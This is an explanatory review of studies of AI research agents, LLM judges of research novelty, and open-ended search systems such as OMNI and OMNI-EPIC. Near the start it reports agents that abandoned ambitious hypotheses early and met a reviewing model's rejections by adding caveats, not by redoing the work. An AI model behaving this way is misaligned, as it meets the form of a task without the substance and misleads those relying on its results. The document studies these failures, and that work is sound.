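In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no fixed score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was trained to expect. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and access to the open web. The original authors then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

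The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their literature reviews impressed the graders. Their first hypotheses were also good, and the graders noticed a resemblance to their own early approaches.

Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were weak. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and, with more than a hundred hours left, wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. A reviewing model rejected every draft of both papers, and the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting over.

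Kuhn defended commitment to a theory, but these agents weren't committed enough to their hypotheses and were too committed to their fallback plans. An agent can therefore produce an unadventurous paper even if its original idea was adventurous.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, but two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The agents had to hand in a paper, which may have encouraged the negative result. Several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they point out. The co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement or had locked themselves into a plan.

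### Taste, budget or the task

If inherited taste explains the conventional results, agents should pass over good options that they know about and have the resources to use. Twist's language choices come closest to showing this, since the models could just as easily have used a different language. The other evidence is weaker. ASI-ARCH's exotic parts appeared more often among the losing designs than among the 105 winners, so the models did propose them and the tests filtered them out. But a brief test favours parts that earlier researchers have already made to work with standard settings, so the exotic parts may have needed more tuning than they got.

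The range of ideas also depends heavily on the agents' instructions. In 200 trials on Parameter Golf, ten agents with identical prompts produced about as much variety as 41 equally common ideas would. Ten agents with different specialities, such as the optimizer or the loss, produced the equivalent of 135, but did only slightly better on the task (1.0731 against 1.0745, where lower is better). Specialists who couldn't read the shared log still produced the equivalent of 122, but found only 3 improvements, compared with 16 for specialists who could.

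A small budget can make conventional choices sensible. Suppose a tuning trial has a one in ten chance of improving a score by 0.3%, and a trial of a new mechanism has a one in 500 chance of improving it by 10%. On average, tuning gains 0.03% per trial and trying new mechanisms gains 0.02%. With 75 trials, an agent that tries only new mechanisms has about a 14% chance of finding an improvement.

On Parameter Golf, the first 200 trials cut the score by 0.0079 and the next 700 by only 0.0009. Riskier ideas should have looked better once the easy gains ran out, but no new paradigm appeared. The agents had little room to change course, because Ning and colleagues had fixed their specialities in advance and each trial had to finish training in ten minutes. Budget is a weaker explanation in the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, where both Claude agents left more than half of their model budget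 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, used up a budget of the same size in about two days.

The people who built the tasks account for much of the rest. They chose the questions in all these projects, and in the searches and training loops they also supplied working code and a score. An agent that has to lower the loss of a given transformer can't show whether it would question the transformer. People sometimes filter the ideas as well. *CodeScientist* (2025) reports six discoveries that its developers call incremental, but they had picked the 50 ideas it tested partly because those looked easy to implement.

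Varying the starting point would make these explanations easier to separate. One group of agents could receive a program that trains a network by gradient descent, and another an equally good program that trains it without gradients, with the same budget and score. If each group kept its original method, the starting code would explain the choice. If both drifted towards gradient descent without properly testing the alternative, an inherited preference would be the better explanation.

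## Measuring novelty when the judge learned from the same papers

Many research agents rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks ideas in place of human reviewers. In DeepScientist, for example, a judge's scores largely decided which of several thousand ideas the system would test. If the judge learned from the same papers as the model that proposed the ideas, it may overlook the same earlier work and accept the same assumptions. It is hard to find out how much this matters, partly because people mean different things by "novel."

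### Three meanings of novelty

An idea is new to the judge if the judge has never seen it or doesn't recall it. It is new to the literature if no published work contains it. It is new in kind if it departs from the questions, methods or assumptions of the current paradigm.

Training a language model with evolution strategies instead of gradient descent would be a different kind of approach from how people train language models today, but the idea is already in the literature. A reviewer who doesn't know about evolution strategies may call it highly novel. A new formula for an optimizer could be absent from the literature without being a different kind of approach.

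Absence from the literature depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, even though it looks like the most objective of these. A signal-processing engineer could correctly call DeepScientist's wavelet detector old, while a specialist in text detection could correctly call it new.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison between a model's ideas and those of experts. Each of 49 researchers in natural language processing had ten days to propose a new way of prompting language models on a topic such as factual accuracy or mathematics. An agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) read papers on the same topics and wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic. The same model then ranked its own ideas.

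After a model had rewritten all the proposals in one style, 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a ten-point scale, they rated the model's ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the ideas from human researchers 4.84.

That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the model is old and the human ideas weren't people's best. The human writers spent 5.5 hours each on average, and 37 of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent could choose from 4,000 attempts per topic, though only about 200 were distinct.

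The study's measurements of reviewers and judges have held up better. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether one half could tell which ideas the other half had ranked in the top quarter and which in the bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, so people agree more once they can see results. The best LLM judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, and The AI Scientist's automated reviewer only 43.3%. Yet the best judge had picked the accepted submission in 71.4% of pairs when the researchers converted the ICLR papers into proposals. Predicting a conference's decisions well did not ensure that it would agree with reviewers of untested ideas.

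In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 experts to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. The experts could change details such as datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a human or the model.

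| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished paper | Model ideas, proposal | Model ideas, finished paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on every measure. With one average score per idea, the remaining differences between human and model ideas could all be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. But scores for the model's ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas, by a statistically significant margin on all four measures.

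The lower effectiveness scores are easy to explain, since reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether a method would work. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because the methods hadn't changed and running experiments can't affect whether a method was already in the literature when Claude proposed it. Other researchers may have published similar ideas in the meantime, but the human ideas had also aged and their novelty scores stayed the same. Most likely, the first reviewers were rating how new the proposals seemed to them. A proposal with an unfamiliar name and a confident description can seem new until someone has to say how it differs from existing methods.

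Si and colleagues looked for other explanations. Six of the model's ideas originally called for studies with human participants, such as native speakers of several languages, which the experts replaced with automatic evaluation to save money. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions. Proposal scores generally predicted the finished papers' scores only weakly, and among the model's ideas, the more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting papers. All the ideas were about prompting, though, so the results may not hold for research that needs new mathematics or large training runs.

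### Research questions that judges prefer

Proposals are hard to judge because they mix a question, a method and a guess about results. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) therefore tests LLM judges on research questions alone. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 well-cited computer science papers from 2025 and early 2026. Models derived each question by identifying which earlier papers had influenced a paper and which gaps in them its authors had tried to fill. People checked 50 of the questions against the papers and agreed that the papers addressed all 50.

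Six models then read the earlier papers, and each wrote five questions per case. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. The researchers compared the best score among each model's five questions with the score of the authors' single question.

Both judges rated the best question from GPT-5.5, the strongest model, as less obvious than the authors' question in 27.2% of cases when they scored each question separately, and in 49.1% when they saw all six together. Sinhahajari and colleagues then had two experts compare the questions in 50 of the cases without knowing which came from a model.

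| Rater | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The comparison favours the models because it sets the best of a model's five questions against the authors' one. A judge that scored all six at random, with no ties, would put one of the model's questions on top 83% of the time, almost exactly Gemini's 82%. Gemini's scores weren't random, since across the whole benchmark the weakest model won only 39.5% of the comparisons Gemini judged and GPT-5.5 won 79.3%. But some of the judges' preference for the models' questions must come from taking the best of five.

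The experts also had an advantage because the authors' questions came from highly cited papers. These questions were good by the field's standards, and an expert might have recognised some of them.

The experts complained that the generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the papers the model had read. To test this, the researchers asked the judges to score how closely each question was tied to a single paper, dataset or metric. The judges now favoured the authors' questions in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. So the judges could detect the narrowness when asked, but it did not lower their novelty scores and may even have raised them. After the researchers removed restrictive instructions from the prompt, Gemini wrote broader questions, but its own originality scores for them fell from 2.39 to 1.90.

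Sinhahajari and colleagues go further and say that the experts' novelty judgements strongly correlate with narrowness. Their data don't support that for individual questions. Expert 1's choices matched Gemini's narrowness scores in 72% of cases, but Expert 1 and Gemini both usually picked the authors' question, so about 66% would have matched by chance. Expert 2's choices matched in 46% of cases, compared with about 48% expected by chance.

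### The wording of the prompt

A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of the request. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) collected 154 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that scored in the top tenth of their area and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired each abstract with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt, given only the research area and no access to the literature. They treated the human idea as the more novel one and asked six judges to choose between the two.

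One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one of the ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 chose the human idea in 93.5% of pairs when the prompt mentioned the reviewers, compared with 40.9% when it didn't. Its verdict differed between the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs.

Predicting reviewers' judgments is slightly different from giving an opinion, but anyone building a judge could reasonably have chosen either prompt. The rewording also affected GPT-5.4 the most. GPT-5.2's accuracy changed by only about 6 points, counting ties as half right. On pairs of human papers, the same rewording changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 7 points, so a developer who tested it on published work would have thought it fairly stable.

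A second change to the instructions suggests that judges tend to credit methods that string together familiar parts unless they are warned not to. The standard prompt included such warnings. Deleting them made all six judges worse on pairs that included a generated idea, and mostly made no difference on pairs of human papers. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models have an unusually strong preference for synthesis.

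To check their assumption that the human ideas were more novel, Sternlicht and colleagues showed 30 pairs to a computer science professor who didn't know the source of either idea. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of them. The professor picked the human idea in all 30 and called none of the generated ideas novel. For one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had proposed a network that would learn how sound, images and words influence one another over time. It wrote that existing approaches failed to capture this, but the professor pointed to an earlier paper with more than 3,000 citations.

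This is good evidence that the judge was wrong on those pairs, although it comes from a single expert. The comparison between people and models is unfair to the models, because the human ideas were among the best of thousands and each generated idea was one unaided attempt by an older model.

Unstable judges can also mislead people who compare two systems. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare its own ideas with those of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model won 38.3% of pairs under one prompt and 66.9% under another. A developer could report either result in good faith. Training a model on these scores would teach it whatever the prompt's wording favoured.

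### How much a judge's agreement is worth

Asking the judge several times and averaging the results can reduce instability, at least where the errors are random. Errors that the judge shares with the generator are more serious because averaging can't remove them.

Suppose a model generates 125 ideas, of which 25 are new and 100 are already published. It recognises 80 of the published ones and drops them, leaving 45 proposals, of which 25 (56%) are new. A judge then checks the 45. Suppose the judge never mistakes a new idea for an old one and, like the model, recognises 80% of published ideas overall.

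If the gaps in the judge's knowledge are unrelated to the generator's, it catches 16 of the 20 old ideas that got through. It approves 29 proposals, 86% of them new. If it has exactly the same gaps, it catches none of the 20 and approves all 45, so its approval adds no information. Suppose instead that the judge must miss ten of the 20 because both models lack the same knowledge, and that it catches 80% of the other ten. It then approves 37 proposals, 68% of them new.

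In every one of these cases, the judge would score 80% on a test of ordinary published ideas. Its accuracy differs between cases only on the ideas that the generator failed to recognise, which are the ones the judge has to check. Adding judges with the same gaps wouldn't help.

A shared prior could also lead a judge to reject good ideas, because it may mark down a proposal for contradicting the field's assumptions. A generator with the same assumptions would rarely make such a proposal, so a developer would see few such rejections and might conclude that the judge accepts unconventional ideas.

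To measure shared errors, you need ideas whose novelty has been established independently. You can then count how often two models are wrong about the same idea and compare that with the rate expected by chance. None of these studies did this for generators and judges, but their figures allow some rough checks.

The two judges in RQ-Bench, Gemini and DeepSeek, agreed on 52% of the 50 cases, and each agreed with the experts on between 22% and 40%. These figures are little evidence that the judges share a taste the experts lack. Gemini chose GPT-5.5's question 82% of the time and DeepSeek 52%, so they would have agreed on about 47% of cases even if their choices had been unrelated, and 50 cases are too few to distinguish 52% from 47%. The low agreement between experts and judges is also close to what unrelated choices would give, because the experts usually favoured one side and the judges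 the other.

When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini's broader questions, the judges agreed on 62% of cases, against about 35% expected by chance. This is better evidence that the judges have something in common, though that could be correct judgment as well as shared error. The two experts agreed about 10 points more than chance in both tests.

Both judges gave the highest win rates to questions from GPT-5.5, which neither judge's developer made. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that models favour whatever they would have written themselves.

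Sternlicht and colleagues come closest to testing a model on its own ideas, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 both wrote the generated ideas and served as one of the judges. The table shows how often each judge picked the right idea under the standard prompt, counting ties as wrong.

| Judge | Pairs of human papers | Human paper against a Claude Sonnet 4.5 idea |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% |
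| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the largest fall, as expected if shared priors matter. But it was already the weakest judge, and about half of its failures on its own ideas were ties, so some of the fall may be indecision. GPT-5.1, from a different company than the generator, also fell about 21 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, did slightly better on the generated ideas than on human papers.

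The effects of rewording prompts are evidence of instability, but only weak evidence of shared priors. If anything, they suggest that the judges' errors differ, since the same change often helped one judge and harmed another. The judges' preference for narrow questions and combinations of familiar parts is more systematic. It could come from training on the same papers, but also from post-training that rewards polished text or from prompts that define novelty loosely. On this evidence, the shared-prior argument is logically sound, but nobody has shown how large the effect is for research ideas.

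### Other ways to test novelty

Letting the judge search the literature to fill gaps in its memory helped less than one would expect. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave judges five relevant abstracts for each idea, accuracy rose by at most 16 points, and for most judges it hardly changed. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol with unlimited web searches, did no better than Claude Opus 4.5 without them and cost ten times as much as the standard judges with retrieval. The AI Scientist's own check against Semantic Scholar scored lower than a single plain prompt to the same model.

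The researchers examined ten ideas that GPT-5.4 judged correctly from memory but wrongly after seeing the abstracts. For some good ideas, it matched each part to a different paper and dismissed the idea as a synthesis, even where reviewers had praised the combination. It might reject Haithem Taha's theory of lift in the same way, since Hertz's principle and the equations for airflow had both been published long before. For some weak ideas, it recognized from memory that the parts were familiar, but approved the idea after seeing that none of the five abstracts contained all of it. Failing to find an idea in a search is weak evidence that it's absent from the literature, and a search can't show whether the idea is new in kind.

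Copying is a related problem, because a model can restate a published method in different words and under a new name. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, had annotators trace model-written research documents back to earlier work. People can do this by recognising the mechanism behind the new wording, but only if they know the source or look in the right place. The check also doesn't detect ideas that copy no single paper but still change very little.

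Comparing embeddings takes much less work, but it can give the wrong answer. In RQ-Bench, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were (0.612 versus 0.590, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction), although the experts thought the generated questions stayed too close to those papers. This is a reason for caution about studies such as Tang and Yang's, which treat distance from the starting papers as a sign of exploration.

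Expert panels are the usual standard for judging novelty, but experts often disagree. The two experts in RQ-Bench chose the same winner in 60% of the first 50 cases and 54% of the next 50. A larger panel would average out individual quirks, but its members could still share errors, as models can, because they learned their field from the same textbooks and journals. Experts may know obscure work that a model doesn't recall, which makes them good at spotting old ideas, but they are less reliable on ideas that are new in kind, for the reasons Kuhn gave. All the human labels in these studies come from people inside the field, and the ICLR papers count as novel because the conference's reviewers judged them novel.

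Carrying out an idea replaces some opinion with evidence, but it is expensive. The follow-up by Si and colleagues took about 4,400 hours of expert work for 43 small projects, with roughly $115,000 in pay. It also tests whether an idea works, which is a separate question from whether it is new. Agents could make experiments much cheaper, though short tests favour methods that people have already tuned.

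Citations measure how much a field eventually used an idea, and they don't depend on anyone's first impression. But they take years to accumulate, and an idea that nobody carries out never gets any. They carry some information about novelty, since the riskier papers in Foster and colleagues' data received more citations on average. However, scientists mostly use work that fits what they are already doing, so a paper that breaks with the paradigm may go uncited for as long as the paradigm lasts.

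## Models of human interest in open-ended search

People supplied the problem, or at least the field, for most of the agents described so far. Researchers who study open-ended search want programs that keep finding worthwhile problems without such help. Citations arrive too late to guide these choices, because they take years and an agent working alone has to choose its next problem within hours. Some of the programs instead use a language model, trained on human text, to decide which new problems are interesting enough to explore. A language model in this role is called a model of interestingness.

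### What open-ended means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to some observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The products are new if there is always a later one that is harder to predict, so that for any *t* and any *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). They are learnable if seeing more of them always makes later ones easier to predict, so that ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*.

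A television showing random static fails this test because the observer soon learns that every pattern is equally likely, and after that nothing is new. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise also fails. Every channel is surprising, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so nothing is learnable.

The definition covers interest only indirectly, through the features that the observer tries to predict. An agent rewarded only for doing something new has no reason to stop making small variations. A kitchen robot could keep slightly rearranging the cutlery indefinitely, and a research agent could keep making small changes to optimizer formulas.

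### Stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued in *Abandoning Objectives* that the obvious alternative, rewarding progress towards a goal, often fails for ambitious goals because the steps that lead to a goal may not resemble it. Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them. To escape, you have to push them together first. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate steps stepping stones.

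Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal. It scores each candidate by how differently it behaves from earlier ones, as the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours among them:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μ*ᵢ).

In one experiment, simulated robots had to find their way through a maze, and novelty search compared them by where they ended up. A search that rewards closeness to the exit can fill up with robots stuck in a dead end beside it. Novelty search stops rewarding that dead end once enough robots have ended up there. It solved the maze in significantly fewer attempts than goal-directed search. It also evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved by goal-directed search.

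Lehman and Stanley explain that many different robot programs behave the same way, so a maze has fairly few behaviours to search. Research problems, by contrast, have endless variants that differ slightly in behaviour and lead nowhere.

### OMNI

Lehman and Stanley also worked on the best-known attempt to filter out such variants, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023). *OMNI* trained game-playing agents by reinforcement learning and used a two-step program to choose which tasks they practised.

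It first estimated learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has changed recently. It corrected the success rate for how often random actions would succeed, kept a fast and a slow running average of the result, and took the absolute difference between them. Tasks the agent had mastered or couldn't yet do at all showed little change, so they received little practice.

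The program then gave a language model a list of tasks that the agent already did well and asked which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. The program multiplied the weight of every task that the model labeled boring by 0.001. Suppose that only two tasks show any progress, "collect seven wood" with a weight of 0.20 and "make a stone pickaxe" with 0.05. If the weights depended on learning progress alone, the agent would spend 80% of its practice on wood. If the model labels that task boring, its weight falls to 0.0002 and its share of practice to about 0.4%.

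Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where they mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 generated the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the typical agent learned in ten runs.

| Environment | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | Learning progress and interest |
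|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time, or 60% in the kitchen environment. The interest filter helped even on the full set of Crafter tasks, most of which it had filtered out. In Crafter and BabyAI, it did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' own list of interesting tasks.

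However, the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. In Crafter, these were repeats such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and in further tests they were combinations or rewordings of the interesting tasks. GPT-3 recognised the boring tasks easily, as almost anyone would. None of the experiments required a judgement that people disagree about or once got wrong.

### OMNI-EPIC

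The tasks in OMNI came from fixed environments. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write new environments as Python code for a physics simulator, in which a small wheeled robot learned to solve them. Each round went as follows:

1. The program picks a task at random from its archive, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including failures, and gives them to a model, which proposes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
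2. A model writes the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A model compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it isn't interestingly new, the program discards it.
4. The robot trains on the task, starting from the skills it learned on a similar one. The program can revise a task that proves too hard, and it archives both solved and failed tasks.

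Faldor and colleagues compare the check in step 3 to searching the literature after having an idea. In one long run, they skipped training and treated every task as solved. The run began with three tasks that had no moving objects, and over 200 rounds it produced tasks involving deliveries, lever-operated platforms and football against moving obstacles. In a shorter run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest check rejected only one task. Fifty people who judged the robot's attempts agreed with the automatic success checks 72.7% of the time.

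The team also ran the program without its archive and, separately, without its interest model. The full version covered more of a two-dimensional map of task embeddings than either of these, which suggests that asking for interesting tasks made the search wider. But the team ran each version only three times. If two versions were equally good, all three runs of the full version would still beat all three runs of the other 5% of the time by luck. The full version also had a higher count of new tasks that were solvable and interesting, but a language model decided which ones were interesting, and this gave an advantage to a system built around such a model.

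The tasks often combined earlier ones. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the next task was a bridge with both. Chen and colleagues found similar syntheses in models' research ideas. Faldor and colleagues concede that some tasks may resemble environments in the model's training data, though they found no copies online.

### Why interest might be a good guide

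The argument for these systems starts from the observation that people often sense that something is worth pursuing before they know where it leads. Zhang and colleagues point to children at play, who pick up skills that they only need later. People also write at length about what fascinates and bores them, so a language model can learn those judgements from text. Asking the model takes very little compute compared with training an agent on every possible task. If human interest helps predict what will turn out to be useful, the model gets some of that information from its training text.

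There is reasonable evidence that models pick up human taste. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, found that GPT-4o partly agreed with people about which images are interesting. The best evidence comes from mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, used Mathlib, a large library of theorems with machine-checked proofs, whose contributors list the main results of each file. A language model that saw only the theorems' statements rated a listed result above an unlisted one from the same area in 76% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A simple formula based on features such as the length of the proof and how many layers of earlier results it rests on reached 78%.

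It is harder to show that taste predicts what will be useful. Gangloff looked at 4,244 older papers whose results later authors had cited individually. The language model ranked a cited result above an uncited one from the same paper 59% of the time. A ranking based only on which results the original authors had stated in their introduction, and whether each was a theorem or a lemma, did so 62.5% of the time. The model's judgment of interest therefore predicts later use, but only weakly, and less well than how the original authors presented their results.

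### Why it might confine the search

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object that OMNI in effect selects what a person would want to learn next. An AI system starts with different knowledge and learns differently, so its best next problem may be different. They also doubt that a language model can distinguish promising avenues from dead ends in areas where people have no intuitions yet, which are the areas an open-ended search should eventually reach.

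The problem is worse because the model judges tasks before anyone runs the experiment, so a wrong rejection leaves no evidence that could correct it. OMNI-EPIC discards rejected tasks, and OMNI trains the agent on them so rarely that it will hardly ever make progress. Wrongly accepting a task leads to one failed experiment, which is recorded in the archive.

Lehman and Stanley's argument about goals applies here. Suppose that a discovery depends on four steps, that the model has a 20% chance of accepting each one because none looks worthwhile by itself, and that its decisions are independent. It would accept all four steps 0.16% of the time. If the steps were conventional and each had a 90% chance of acceptance, it would accept all four 66% of the time. Real decisions won't be independent, since a model that accepts one odd step may be more likely to accept the next, but the unconventional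 path's disadvantage still grows with its length.

Gangloff's results also show a limit of inherited taste. The language model was better than the formula at predicting which theorems appear on curated lists, which he attributes to its knowledge of the canon, meaning the results that people teach and survey. It did much worse on new definitions. It ranked the definitions that contributors had marked as important above the others only 55% of the time, compared with 68% for a count of how much later work used each definition. He concludes that mathematicians value a theorem largely for what it contains, but a definition for what it makes possible. This matters for paradigms because a new framework often arrives as a set of definitions, and their value is not yet visible when a judge has to rate them.

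### A judge with the taste of 1975

Neural networks are a good test because their reputation changed so completely. In 1958, newspapers reported excitedly on Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They expected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, though they called for research to check. Backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers, became widely known in 1986, and language models now depend on it.

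If OMNI had been run in 1975, in the era of expert systems, its model would have been trained only on text from before that year. Suppose its tasks included adding rules to a medical expert system and training a network with several layers. Its judgment of them would probably have depended on the wording of the prompt. If the prompt asked what AI researchers consider worthwhile, the text of the time would favour adding rules. If it asked for something interestingly different from a list of rule-based systems, the network might pass easily, because few other tasks would be so different. The training text would also include the enthusiasm for neural networks from 1958.

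The rest of the system might have dropped neural networks anyway. A single-layer network gets at most three of the four cases right on XOR, the function Minsky and Papert made famous, however long it trains. Its learning progress would fall to zero, and OMNI would stop practising the task before consulting a model about whether it was interesting. OMNI-EPIC would add the failure to its archive as a warning when generating later tasks. For example, after the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks about crossing platforms left out pushing.

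Researchers' taste in 1975 was also partly right. Computers were too slow and datasets too small for neural networks to do much that was useful, so it would have been sensible to set them aside for the time being. Ruling them out for good would have been damaging, because a program that removes a line of work from its list has no occasion to reconsider it when computers improve. Researchers did return to networks, partly because a few people hadn't stopped working on them. Kunihiko Fukushima, for instance, published a many-layered network for recognising patterns in 1980, in the middle of the expert-systems era.

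A single example that is known to have succeeded can mislead, though, because most lines of work that were unfashionable in 1975 probably deserved to be. If five in a hundred were worth reviving, a judge that rejected all hundred would be right 95% of the time but miss all five. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether it confines the search.

Researchers' taste may usually change slowly. Gangloff fitted his formula to papers from 2010 to 2018 and used it to predict which results authors would state in the introductions of papers from late 2025 and 2026. It predicted them as well as a formula fitted to the recent papers. A judge several years out of date could therefore assess most results well but still fail in the rare cases where taste reverses.

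### Ways to loosen the filter

Faldor and colleagues suggest that a language model may generalise well beyond human data if it judges each task against a growing archive of discoveries. The archive does help the model avoid repetition, since a task that was interesting in round 5 is a repeat by round 150. But it contains only tasks that the same model let through. The model can use it to recognise that a proposal resembles earlier ones, but still relies on its training text to judge whether an unusual proposal is worth anything.

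**Learning interest from results.** Zhang and colleagues expected that agents would find ways to exploit any fixed model of interest, and they proposed correcting it with new human ratings. This would limit the exploitation but also keep the model close to human taste. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, instead use the discoveries a model leads to. Their program starts with a few mathematical concepts and builds new definitions and conjectures from them. It chooses which concepts to develop using a formula, written as a short Python program, that scores how interesting each one is. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, repeatedly rewrites the best formulas, and the program keeps the ones that lead to more discoveries. The table gives the average number of known concepts, conjectures and theorems that each formula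 led to within a minute.

| Source of the formula | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from arithmetic | Starting from a finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Preference for simple concepts | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 formulas | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best formula | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| Evolved from results | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
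| Evolved, with a library of reusable parts | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

GPT-4o's first formula for how interesting a mathematical concept is did barely better than chance. It favored concepts with long constructions and many connections, which drew the search away from useful ones. A model's first attempt can therefore be improved a great deal. Writing a formula is a harder test than judging a single concept, so this result doesn't rule out that GPT-4o can recognize interesting mathematics.

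However, the score counted only items from a list that the team had drawn up in advance, which for number theory came from an introductory textbook. The method therefore learned only from results that people had chosen to count, and a formula got no credit for leading to a fruitful concept missing from the list. The library of reusable parts sped up the early search, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that it later kept the model to familiar patterns. From two of the three starting points, the model ended with a lower score than the version without the library.

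Herrmann and Schmidhuber would avoid human lists. They measure interest by compression progress, the number of bits a discovery saves in describing everything the system has seen, after counting the bits needed to describe the theory itself. Suppose 1,000 positions of a planet take 20 bits each to write down. A law of motion that takes 500 bits to state and leaves 3 bits of error per position cuts the total from 20,000 bits to 3,500. The system must predict where such savings lie, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied whether past progress predicts future progress. In their mathematical setting it does, and the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

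Measuring interest by a system's own recent progress is sensible on average, but it would have failed for neural networks. Backpropagation spread in 1986, seventeen years after Minsky and Papert's proof. The compression theorem is only loosely comparable, because it concerns a computer searching for shorter descriptions of a fixed string of data, while the mathematics that revived networks came from people who had learned other things in the meantime. Still, a system that followed this rule would have given up on networks well before 1986, even without human prejudice.

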